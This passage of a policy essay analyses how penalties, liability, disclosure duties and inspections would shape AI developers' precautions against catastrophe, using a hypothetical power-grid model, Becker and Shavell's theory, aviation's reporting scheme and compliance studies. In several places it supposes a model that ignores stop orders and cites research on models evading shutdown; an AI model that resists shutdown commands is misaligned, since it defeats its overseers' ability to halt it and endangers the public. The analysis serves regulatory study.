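That is a large sum, but it may be small compared with the harm. If a blackout does $100 billion of damage, the cut-off prevents an average of $1.5 billion of damage a year for $40 million, so society would want it installed. The standard advice is to set the penalty equal to the harm and then raise it to allow for offenders who escape punishment. That gives $125 billion here, and a company that could pay that much would install the cut-off. In this model, then, penalties can work against catastrophes, but they have to be far larger than the ones in current AI laws.

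The calculation leaves out everything else a company might lose. If a blackout would also cost the developer $1 billion in departing customers, the cut-off saves it another $15 million a year on average, and a penalty of about $2.1 billion is enough. But if the precaution would delay a release, its cost also includes the profits the company expects from beating its rivals to market, which raises the penalty needed.

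### What the company believes

The company does not know the true probability of a blackout, so it acts on its own estimate. The penalty needed changes in proportion to the error in that estimate.

| What the company believes about the risk | Believed fall from installing the cut-off | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice its true size | 3 percentage points | $1.7 billion |
| Its true size | 1.5 points | $3.3 billion |
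| A tenth of its true size | 0.15 points | $33 billion |
| A hundredth of its true size | 0.015 points | $333 billion |
| Zero | None | No penalty is enough |

A larger penalty can make up for ordinary optimism about risk. With the $125 billion penalty, a company that underestimated the risk by a factor of 37 would still install the cut-off. This supports heavy penalties where managers know of a danger but tend to play it down. But if they think the danger does not exist, the company will expect to save nothing by installing the cut-off, however large the penalty.

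Becker says his approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, and critics who reject it on those grounds misrepresent it. The model also applies to companies that are mistaken about risk, and predicts that a company that sees no risk will not pay to reduce it.

Under the formula, a decision about the cut-off also depends on how much an executive believes it would reduce the risk from one particular model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. He is clearly aware of catastrophic risk, but his estimate concerns AI in general. An executive who fears AI may still think that a particular model is safe, or that a model dangerous enough to matter would get around the cut-off. Either belief brings the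 expected benefit of the precaution close to zero.

There is some reason to expect firms to underestimate the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many start-ups. Competition may add to the problem, because when several developers could release a similar model, the one that most underestimates the danger has the least reason to wait. Spending on precautions also depends on what the people who control the budget believe. In the earlier example, the release committee's estimate of the risk would have justified no spending, even though the engineer's would have justified a good deal.

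Companies also have to guess the chance of being punished for an accident. A regulator can do more to correct this guess, because each penalty it imposes is evidence that it punishes accidents. But for a catastrophe that has never happened, the regulator has no past penalties to point to.

### A precaution that the company runs badly

The same cut-off would achieve only 30 percent of what it should in an organizationally incompetent firm where alarms go to an engineer who left in March and nobody is on duty many nights. It would lower the yearly risk by 0.45 percentage points instead of 1.5. The firm would still pay the full $40 million, so the penalty needed to justify the expense would rise to about $11 billion.

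That figure applies only if the managers know how badly the cut-off works. If they don't, they expect the full benefit, and any penalty above $3.3 billion will persuade them to install it. They then believe that the yearly risk is 0.5 percent when it is 1.55 percent. This case seems more likely, since managers who knew that the night shift was empty would presumably try to fill it. An outside observer would see the company respond to the penalty exactly as the model predicts, but the public would get less than a third of the intended protection.

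A higher penalty would make the managers more anxious to avoid a blackout, but they think they have already dealt with the problem. Suppose that proper staffing and regular drills would cost $20 million a year and raise the cut-off's effectiveness from 30 to 90 percent. That would reduce the risk by another 0.9 points, which is worth the money at any penalty above about $2.8 billion. The penalty that persuaded the company to install the cut-off was therefore already large enough to justify running it properly. The managers were missing a fact about their own night shift, and they would not have learned it from a penalty twice as large.

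A very large penalty might still improve management indirectly, if it worried the board enough to pay for an independent check of every safety system. That could well happen at a company that suspects its own weaknesses. But a badly run company that is confident in itself may see little reason to order such a check, even though it needs one most. Money also can't solve some problems quickly. If only a few hundred people in the world can do a certain kind of safety work, companies can bid for them, but the industry as a whole can't have more of them by next month.

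### When the company cannot pay

The analysis so far depends on the company being able to pay every penalty in full. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full amount owed "judgment-proof", and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything he has. If the developer of the grid model is worth $2 billion, it will treat a $125 billion penalty as a $2 billion penalty. The cut-off then saves the developer at most $24 million a year, so it will not spend $40 million on it, even if its managers know the true risk exactly.

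Shavell shows that such companies also take on too many dangerous activities. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility would bear only a small part of the loss. The developer might sell its model to grid operators for the same reason.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care avoids the penalty entirely instead of just making it less likely. In the example, if the cut-off counts as proper care, installing it removes the whole 2 percent risk of a penalty, and the penalty needed falls from $3.3 billion to $2.5 billion. A developer worth $3 billion would therefore install the cut-off under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on the court knowing that a careful developer would have installed the cut-off.

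Catastrophes make the limit more important because they are rare and expensive. Suppose a danger is a hundred times rarer than the blackout but would do $1 trillion of damage. If a $40 million precaution cuts the risk by the same proportion as before, it prevents an average of $150 million of damage a year and is clearly worth having. But the penalty needed is now $333 billion, even though this time the company has judged the risk correctly. The same precaution against a common accident would need only a modest fine. A penalty imposed after the harm cannot work at all for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect it.

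Whether frontier AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the company and the accident. Trout asked in 2025 whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, with net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout was less sure about start-ups such as Anthropic, whose value lay mostly in algorithms and in staff who could leave.

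Anthropic has since outgrown it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares in October 2026, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested a possible valuation above $1 trillion. A penalty of $3.3 billion would take less than 3 percent of that cash. A lack of money therefore no longer looks like a good reason to expect penalties of this size to fail at the largest companies.

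However, Anthropic might be unable to pay the largest penalties. The $333 billion in the example is more than twice its cash. It could sell shares to raise the rest, but investors might not pay much for a company whose product had just caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so suppliers might compete with victims for whatever money was left. Smaller developers would be unable to pay even much smaller penalties.

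Compulsory insurance can help, since a company that cannot afford to pay for the damage may be able to afford a premium based on the average damage. If the insurer can check whether the cut-off works, it can charge less for a safer model, and the company gains from the precaution every year instead of only in the year of an accident. But Shavell warns that if the insurer cannot observe how careful the company is, insurance makes matters worse, because even the company's own assets are no longer at risk. An insurer could probably verify that a cut-off existed, but it would be harder to check whether someone was alert and ready to use it.

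Firms may also be unable to buy enough insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the question, thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which would include the blackout. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in a filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

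Legislatures sometimes weaken a company's incentive to take precautions by capping its liability below what it could pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it, even though the damage could be greater. A statutory maximum fine similarly lets a rich AI developer treat a disaster as a fixed expense, unless victims can sue for the rest of their losses.

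### Penalties for skipping a required step

The rather discouraging account so far concerns penalties that follow an accident. The state can also punish the breach of a process duty, whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a safety regulation requires. The state can fine the owner even if there has been no fire.

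For the grid model, the law might require a six-week test of stop orders that costs $2 million. If the regulator catches half of the companies that skip the test, any fine above $4 million makes it cheaper to run it. The company compares the cost of the test with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The probability of a blackout does not affect this comparison, so even managers who think the danger is a fantasy will run the test.

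Fining a company for omitting a safety test is the best answer to the objection that sanctions cannot work on a company that does not see the hazard. A company that puts the risk of a blackout at zero would ignore a $333 billion penalty for causing one, but it would respond to a $5 million fine for omitting the test if it believed that the regulator might catch it. It can learn that from inspections in the first year.

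A penalty for omitting a precaution also largely avoids the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example, an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state waits for the harm, it can deter only people with assets of at least 500, because for anyone with less, the expected loss is below 50. If it punishes the act itself every time, it can deter anyone with assets of at least 50. Similarly, a small AI developer can pay a fine for a missed test even if it could never pay for the damage from a blackout.

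The fine still has to be large enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would not induce a firm to run a $2 million test, even if the regulator caught every omission. The cost of a test also includes profits lost to any delay it causes. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that holding back a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If a six-week delay would cost the grid developer $100 million in profits, the fine has to exceed $204 million. A regulator could avoid the need for fines that large by blocking the model's release until it has seen the test results.

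Frequent inspections keep the fine needed for deterrence within what a company can pay. Becker's model favors rare inspections and heavy fines for offenders who care only about average results, because inspectors are expensive and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. But a regulator that caught one omission in a thousand would need a fine of more than $2 billion to deter a company from skipping the $2 million test, and small developers would be judgment-proof again.

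A fine for skipping a test also does not ensure that the company runs the test well. A badly managed developer might use the wrong version of the model or lose half the records. An inspector can at least notice these failures before an accident, whereas a penalty that depends on harm gives nobody a reason to inspect until the harm has occurred.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to know which test to require. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, explains that the state can set a strict penalty for harm knowing only how much harm occurred, but to set the right penalty for an act, it must also know how likely the act was to cause harm. Penalties for acts therefore work best when the state understands the danger better than the company does. Shavell's example is an insecticide that the state knows is carcinogenic but a user does not.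 Threatening the user with liability for cancer would achieve little, so the state might forbid the insecticide. It could also tell him about the danger. The same applies to the developer that missed the published research on models evading shutdown.

When a company knows more than the state, Shavell's reasoning favors penalizing it after harm occurs, because the threat of a penalty leaves the choice of precautions to whoever understands them best. Frontier developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does. But catastrophic AI harms are so large and rare that the penalty may exceed what the company owns, or concern a danger it does not believe in. The theory does not determine whether these problems outweigh the developer's better knowledge.

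A legislature can try to avoid the dilemma roughly as SB 53 does, by fining companies that fail to run tests they chose themselves. The fine then works whether or not the managers believe in the danger, but their beliefs have already influenced which tests they chose.

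## How penalties change what firms test for and report

The calculations above take a company's beliefs about its model as given, but those beliefs depend on how much evidence the company decides to collect. If it never runs a stop test for longer than three days, its managers can honestly say that they have seen no fault. Penalties affect how hard a company looks for faults, and some give it a reason not to look.

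### Liability for what a firm failed to find

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) analyzes a firm that does not know whether its activity is dangerous but can find out at a fixed cost, such as by paying for more laboratory tests. As Goeschl and Pfrommer's *Learning by Negligence* (2015) summarizes the result, strict liability gives the firm the right incentives both to investigate and to take care. The firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant, and a test shows it which precautions are worth buying.

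Suppose the developer of the grid model thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its model has the stop-order fault. A six-week test costing $2 million would show whether it does, and a repair would cost $200 million. A faulty model has a 5 percent chance of causing a blackout, for which the developer would owe the full $100 billion of damage. If the developer neither tests nor repairs, it expects to pay $500 million. If it tests, and repairs the model only when it finds the fault, it expects to spend $22 million. It will therefore test, even if it thinks the chance of a fault is only one in 2,000.

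The main argument that sanctions can reduce unknown hazards is that managers who would never pay $200 million to repair a fault they doubt exists may well pay $2 million to check for it. They must have thought of the fault, though, or at least believe that open-ended testing might reveal something expensive.

Under negligence, a firm's incentive to test depends on how the court defines proper care, and Shavell compared several definitions. If the court asks only whether the firm was careful given what it actually knew, a developer that skipped the test owes nothing because it knew of no fault to repair, so it gains by not testing. The incentives are right if the court asks what care the firm would have taken after a sensible amount of investigation, or treats the failure to investigate as negligence. They are wrong again if the court judges the firm by the true state of the world, including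 facts that were not worth the cost of discovering. To reduce ignorance, a negligence rule for AI would therefore have to count testing as part of care.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that a cautious firm that can buy insurance may prefer not to learn how dangerous it is, even when the information is free. A firm that does not know can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. A firm that finds out takes on classification risk, the chance of learning that it is one of the dangerous firms and will have to pay more. Knowing also helps the firm choose better precautions, and either effect can be larger. The result holds under both strict liability and negligence. It probably matters less for the largest AI developers, which can absorb ordinary losses and cannot buy cover for extraordinary ones. Trout also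 reports critics' complaint that some insurers have encouraged customers to hide information or tick boxes to avoid liability.

In Shavell's model, a firm can learn everything it needs from tests before anyone gets hurt, but Goeschl and Pfrommer point out that people discover some dangers only by using a product. They cite a study claiming that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States later prove to have serious adverse effects that pre-approval trials missed. Strict liability may discourage so many people from using a new technology that society never learns how dangerous it is. In their model, a well-designed negligence rule can do better by letting the users who would benefit most go ahead with strict precautions.

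That is a reasonable way to learn about a drug's side effects. It is much less attractive for the grid model, because the first informative accident could be the blackout. The developer might still learn something at tolerable risk from a trial on a small island's grid. Goeschl and Pfrommer also assume that everyone can observe the results of use, but when an AI model misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, others learn of it only if the developer tells them.

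### When finding a fault costs more than missing it

If the penalty for a blackout were $1 billion instead of $100 billion, a developer that found the fault would expect a $200 million repair to save it only $50 million in penalties, so it would not make the repair. Because the test result would not change what the developer does, it would have no reason to spend $2 million on the test.

A legislature might respond by requiring developers to repair any fault they know about. This makes testing much less attractive to developers, even though it sounds like an improvement.

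| Average cost to the developer | Does not test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $0 | $2 million |
| Repair (10% chance of $200 million) | $0 | $20 million |
| Penalty (10% × 5% × $1 billion) | $5 million | $0 |
| Total | $5 million | $22 million |

Testing costs $22 million and saves $5 million, so the developer will not test unless skipping the test costs it more than $17 million. If the regulator catches half of the developers that skip it, the fine for skipping has to exceed $34 million. The legislature could instead raise the penalty for the blackout above $4.4 billion, and the developer would then test without a separate fine.

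A heavier penalty for willful violations can have the same effect as the duty to repair. If the developer would owe $1 billion for a blackout it did not foresee but $5 billion for one caused by a fault it knew about, it would repair any fault it found, because the repair costs $200 million and saves an average of $250 million in penalties. But before testing, it faces the same choice as in the table, and the difference in penalties leaves it $17 million better off, on average, if it doesn't test. This incentive exists even if, as most people think, a firm that knowingly endangers the public deserves more punishment than one that makes a mistake.

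Requiring a test does not fully solve the problem, because the developer may be able to choose an ineffective one. Suppose a three-day test costs $500,000 and has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault, which usually appears after several weeks. Running it leaves the developer about $2 million worse off than not testing, while the six-week test leaves it $17 million worse off. If the law accepts either test, the developer saves $15 million by choosing the three-day test, which will probably find nothing.

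Courts have a doctrine for deliberate ignorance, but it is narrow. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A committee that put the chance of a fault at 10 percent and turned down the long test to save time would probably not meet that standard. Its members might turn down the test every year because the case for it never seems quite strong enough, without feeling that they are hiding from the truth.

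### Rules that make firms publish what they find

A duty to disclose a hazard can discourage testing in the same way as a duty to repair it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares firms that must disclose whatever they learn about their products' dangers with firms that may withhold it.

A firm that can choose which test results to publish will publish the good ones and withhold the bad ones. Customers know this and are suspicious of firms that publish nothing, but they cannot take silence as proof of danger, because some silent firms never ran a test and a firm with bad results can pass as one of them.

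A simplified version of their model shows how large this effect can be. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Its maker earns $25 million if customers know it is safe, $9 million if they know it is dangerous, and $16 million if nobody knows. When firms must publish their results, a maker that tests earns an average of $17 million, so the test is worth $1 million to it. If firms may keep quiet and half of them test, customers are warier of silence, and a silent maker earns about $13.4 million. A maker that tests then has an even chance of earning $25 million or $13.4 million, an average of $19.2 million. The test is now worth $5.8 million, both because the firm can hide a bad result and because customers distrust a firm that reports no result.

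Forced disclosure therefore gives customers all the information firms have, but firms collect less. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society. They also note that a disclosure duty could discourage testing so much that firms would have little to disclose.

The comparison between the two disclosure rules changes with liability. If courts apply negligence and set the standard of care correctly, firms meet the standard, never have to pay, and behave as they would without liability. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect, because customers who expect full compensation do not care how dangerous the product is. The strict liability result does not carry over well to a catastrophe, because nobody can compensate the several thousand people who die in the blackout, and most victims will not be the developer's customers.

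Polinsky and Shavell's model also assumes that information is useful because it helps customers decide what to buy. For the grid model, good news matters much less to the public than bad news, which firms suppress when they can. On the other hand, a developer that privately discovers the fault might quietly repair it, and Polinsky and Shavell leave this possibility out by having firms choose their precautions before they learn the risk. It is hard to say which omission matters more. A legislature probably should not add a disclosure duty without asking who will make sure that firms produce the information to be disclosed.

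Polinsky and Shavell accept that forced disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test flame resistance for only 30 minutes, and they need not test whether the smoke is poisonous.

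### Limited immunity in aviation

Aviation regulators have spent fifty years trying to get people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, but the warning had not reached TWA. *Flying* magazine traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to a fatal accident that exposed this failure to share information across the industry.

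The system began in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send it confidential reports of hazards and errors. NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces aviation rules, so people do not have to report their errors to the agency that might punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes.

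People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still make a finding against them, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if they meet certain conditions, according to Rotor & Wing International. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the person must also have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have become aware of it.

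These conditions remove much of the incentive to stay ignorant. A pilot who should have noticed a mistake cannot extend the deadline by not noticing it. NASA also forwards reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the sender's name attached, so nobody can use the system to escape punishment for a crash. The immunity mainly covers near misses and small lapses, which would otherwise stay hidden.

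The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a flight-training company. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* records no breach of confidentiality in more than 30 years of NASA's management. *Flying* credits the reports with influencing FAA policy and helping to identify the causes of problems.

None of this shows how many accidents the immunity has prevented, because flying became much safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport could mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report. Fewer pilots would plausibly report without the immunity, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many fewer.

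In 2015, the FAA extended the same idea to its own enforcement. Under its new compliance policy, inspectors would normally respond to simple mistakes, flawed procedures and lack of understanding with training or improved procedures. They would reserve penalties for people who broke rules intentionally or recklessly, or who would not cooperate. This is close to what Kagan and Scholz recommended, since it matches the response to the cause of the violation. Here too, there is little evidence of results. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy was achieving its goals.

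The obvious objection to such schemes is that they shelter careless firms. The FAA has had at least one bad experience with a separate program that lets airlines disclose their own violations. In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days. An FAA supervisor knew and let the flights continue. The Transportation Department's inspector general later told Congress that the responsible FAA office had repeatedly accepted Southwest's disclosures without making sure the airline had a comprehensive fix. Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

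The disclosure did at least create a record that investigators later used. The scheme failed because the FAA treated disclosure as a substitute for the repair. A safer rule would grant leniency only if the company stopped the violation and somebody checked that it had. But reporting would then commit the company to paying for the repair, and a company that expected the repair to be expensive would have the same reason to keep quiet as the developer in the table had to avoid testing.

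### What AI developers must know and tell

Several current duties on AI developers depend on what the developer knows. Unlike the aviation rule, SB 53's 15-day deadline does not depend on when the company should have discovered an incident. A developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer's summaries of internal-use risk cover only the assessments it chooses to conduct, so it can also limit what the state learns from them. The Institute recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to discourage willful blindness.

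Europe's AI Act makes it harder for providers to remain unaware of problems with their models. They must track and report serious incidents, and they must evaluate their models whether or not they suspect a problem. Under the Code of Practice, these evaluations should bring out everything the model can do. Providers still have some room to choose tests they expect to pass.

Developers have also disclosed incidents that the law probably did not require them to report. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, even though the episode exposed it to criticism and possibly to prosecution. This is some evidence against the view that the threat of punishment keeps companies silent. But the victim of an intrusion may discover it anyway, so a company has less to gain from hiding it. A company has more to gain from silence when a model ignores a stop order in its own laboratory, because there is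 no outside victim to complain.

OpenAI's record on other incidents is less encouraging. It did not report the RubyGems episode and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government did not learn of that breach until September. California has also complained that OpenAI withheld information about incidents. Fear of punishment could explain the gaps, but so could legal uncertainty, embarrassment or slow internal investigation. Outsiders also cannot count the incidents that a company has kept to itself, so the known cases may make developers look more open than they are.

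In Europe, the Code of Practice already provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further, with a safe harbor like the one in aviation or a promise to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. An exact copy of the aviation scheme might well not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because that scheme excludes accidents and crimes. It would suit the engineer who saw the grid model ignore two stop orders in a test, but her report would be hard to keep anonymous because only a few companies train such models and perhaps only one of them sells to electricity grids.

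Private lawsuits could also discourage disclosure. After a blackout, the families' lawyers would start with the developer's test reports, much as the Midas Project started with OpenAI's published promises. No study seems to have examined whether such uses of disclosures have made AI developers publish less. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to data breaches. They found that lawyers worried about litigation often restrict what investigators write down, and sometimes tell them not to recommend improvements. The company then learns less from its breach.

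Companies can also be sued for failing to disclose a danger. Polinsky and Shavell mention cases over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which this failure was an issue. Anthropic's warnings to investors about catastrophic losses are probably a response to this threat, since shareholders can sue over risks that a company leaves out of its filings. But those warnings are general, and a company can publish them without running any tests. The threat of being sued for nondisclosure does much less to encourage specific warnings, such as a report that one model ignored two stop orders, because a company has to find a fault before anyone can accuse it of hiding it.

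## Studies of penalties, violations and accidents in other industries

The argument about penalties so far has rested mostly on economic theory and hypothetical figures. Economists and criminologists have tested parts of it in industries with enough firms and accidents for statistical study. Some have studied whether sanctions reduce violations, and others whether violations cause accidents. Sanctions will do little to prevent disasters unless both are true.

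The reduction in accidents is roughly the reduction in violations multiplied by the share of accidents that violations cause. If a tougher regulator halves violations, serious accidents fall by about 20 percent in an industry where violations cause 40 percent of them, but by only about 2.5 percent where violations cause 5 percent.

### Penalties and violations

The broadest evidence on sanctions comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and mixtures of these. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies had a significant effect, but it varied with the type of study. Only the mixtures, which the paper likens to Braithwaite's responsive regulation, consistently reduced offending.

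It is unclear whether combining interventions works better than punitive sanctions alone. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier version of the review, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. The average correlations with better behavior were small, at 0.11 for companies facing several kinds of intervention and 0.08 for punitive sanctions alone, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The result for punitive sanctions could be due to chance.

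Most of the underlying studies also compared firms at a single point in time. Regulators tend to punish the worst firms, so punished firms can look bad even if punishment improved them, which would hide some deterrence. But older studies and those with weaker designs generally found more deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent effect is an error. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews of evidence, reports high confidence in Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues. The same team published a plan for an updated review in 2020.

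Averages over so many industries and offences may hide important differences. Two of the better studies reached nearly opposite results.

For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes soon after inspectors rated each home on 31 standards of care. They chose nursing homes because deterrence ought to work well there. The average home had about 40 employees and one director of nursing who ran nearly everything, so a threat that worried the director should have changed what the staff did.

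They asked each director how likely the government was to discover a continuing breach of six standards, how likely it was to impose each of five penalties, and how much each penalty would hurt. Multiplying the answers gives the expected penalty, as in Becker's model. The expected penalty had almost no correlation with compliance (0.02 using the directors' own ratings of their homes and −0.01 using the inspectors'). Only the belief that the state government would detect a breach was associated with better compliance, and that correlation was weak, at about 0.1.

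Braithwaite and Makkai then tried eight ways to find support for the theory and found none. For example, they looked separately at profit-making homes, at directors who had thought about sanctions, and at directors who did not much believe in the standards. Among the 64 directors who owned all or part of their nursing home, those who saw a year in jail for the owner as a more severe penalty did not comply any better than the others.

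This result has limitations. Some directors admitted that their probabilities were wild guesses, and guesses weaken any correlation. On average, the directors put the chance of federal detection at 76 percent, which Braithwaite and Makkai considered unrealistically high, so the study offers little evidence about managers who expect to escape detection. The federal government had also not yet taken formal action against any of the homes under the new standards, so the directors were judging threats they had never seen it carry out.

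*The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a follow-up study, largely replicated the result but found an exception. Threats improved compliance among managers who scored low on a scale of emotionality and worsened it among those who scored high. This suggests that something like the amoral calculator does exist, but only among some managers. Feelings of guilt also predicted later compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite still thought it would be folly to conclude that regulators could manage without sanctions.

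Fines look far more effective in the American paper industry. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp and paper mills, which had to report their discharges of two water pollutants every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators imposed only 24 fines for excessive discharges, averaging $48,000. The statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds in the year after a fine. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined one, presumably because their managers realized they could be fined too. Most of the effect had worn off by the second year.

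Shimshack and Ward separated the effect of fines from that of other enforcement. Formal orders and notices that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had much less effect than an extra fine. Imposing a fine mattered more than its size, since a fine 10 percent larger reduced violations by only about 1 percent more.

Only eight of the 23 regulators in the study fined anyone for these discharges, and a state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in ways that the data don't record. But *When and why do plants comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that enforcement also improved compliance with air pollution rules at 116 mills. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

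The mills' circumstances explain much of the difference from the nursing homes. The discharge limit is a number, and the mill measures its discharge every month, usually knows what to adjust, and has seen a neighbor fined. All four conditions for an effective penalty therefore hold. The violation is also itself the harm, so nobody has to establish whether violations cause accidents.

It is less clear how large a fine has to be to deter violations. $48,000 cannot have been much money to a large mill. But a report on fines at American nursing homes, which its author discusses in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, suggests that penalties below half a percent of annual patient revenue may be too small. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is well below half a percent of annual revenue for every company that could owe it.

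### Inspections and injuries

A third group of researchers measured injuries rather than violations. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012) describes a study in which Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that had not been randomly inspected. The inspected businesses later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

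The figures come from workers' compensation claims because companies' own injury logs can be unreliable. In the late 1980s, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled. This suggests that fines can improve reporting, but also that a company with a low reported injury rate may not be safe.

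The Californian study tested the combined effect of the visit, any citations and fines, and whatever the inspector explained. Levine says that firms may have improved because they repaired a violation, learned something from the inspector or started thinking about safety. The result therefore supports inspection with advice and the possibility of a penalty, but it is not evidence that penalties alone work.

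Calling the study "randomized" also slightly overstates its design. The researchers did not know which firms had been entered in the draw but not selected, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate" for this reason.

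The same three researchers later studied a federal program that used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, serious injuries fell by about 4 percent at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. But inspectors also visited 24 percent of the comparison group within the next three years, which would hide part of the benefit. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel put the reduction at 9 percent over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. The basic finding has held up, but the effect is modest and its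 size depends on the method.

*A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (Gray and Scholz, 1989) studied 6,842 manufacturing plants and predicted that 10 percent more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 percent. For AI, the reason inspections work matters more than the exact percentage. The likelihood of a penalty and its size did not have the matching effects that the expected-penalty model predicts, and a plant's own experience of inspection had a separate effect. *Inside the black box* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005) describes Scholz and Gray's favored explanation, which is that an inspector who finds serious problems may surprise busy managers into attending to safety.

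On this account, even a small penalty can help an organizationally incompetent firm by alerting its managers to a problem, but only if the inspector finds something they had overlooked. If an inspector visited the developer of the grid model, saw that it had passed a three-day test and left satisfied, the visit would only make the managers more confident.

### Violations and accidents

Much less research has examined whether violations cause accidents. In *The Role of OSHA Violations in Serious Workplace Accidents* (1984), the policy researcher John Mendeloff used California's investigations of 645 workplace deaths in 1976 and found that violations of safety standards had contributed to between 13 and 19 percent of them. A panel of safety engineers judged that an inspector visiting the day before the accident could have detected only about half of those violations.

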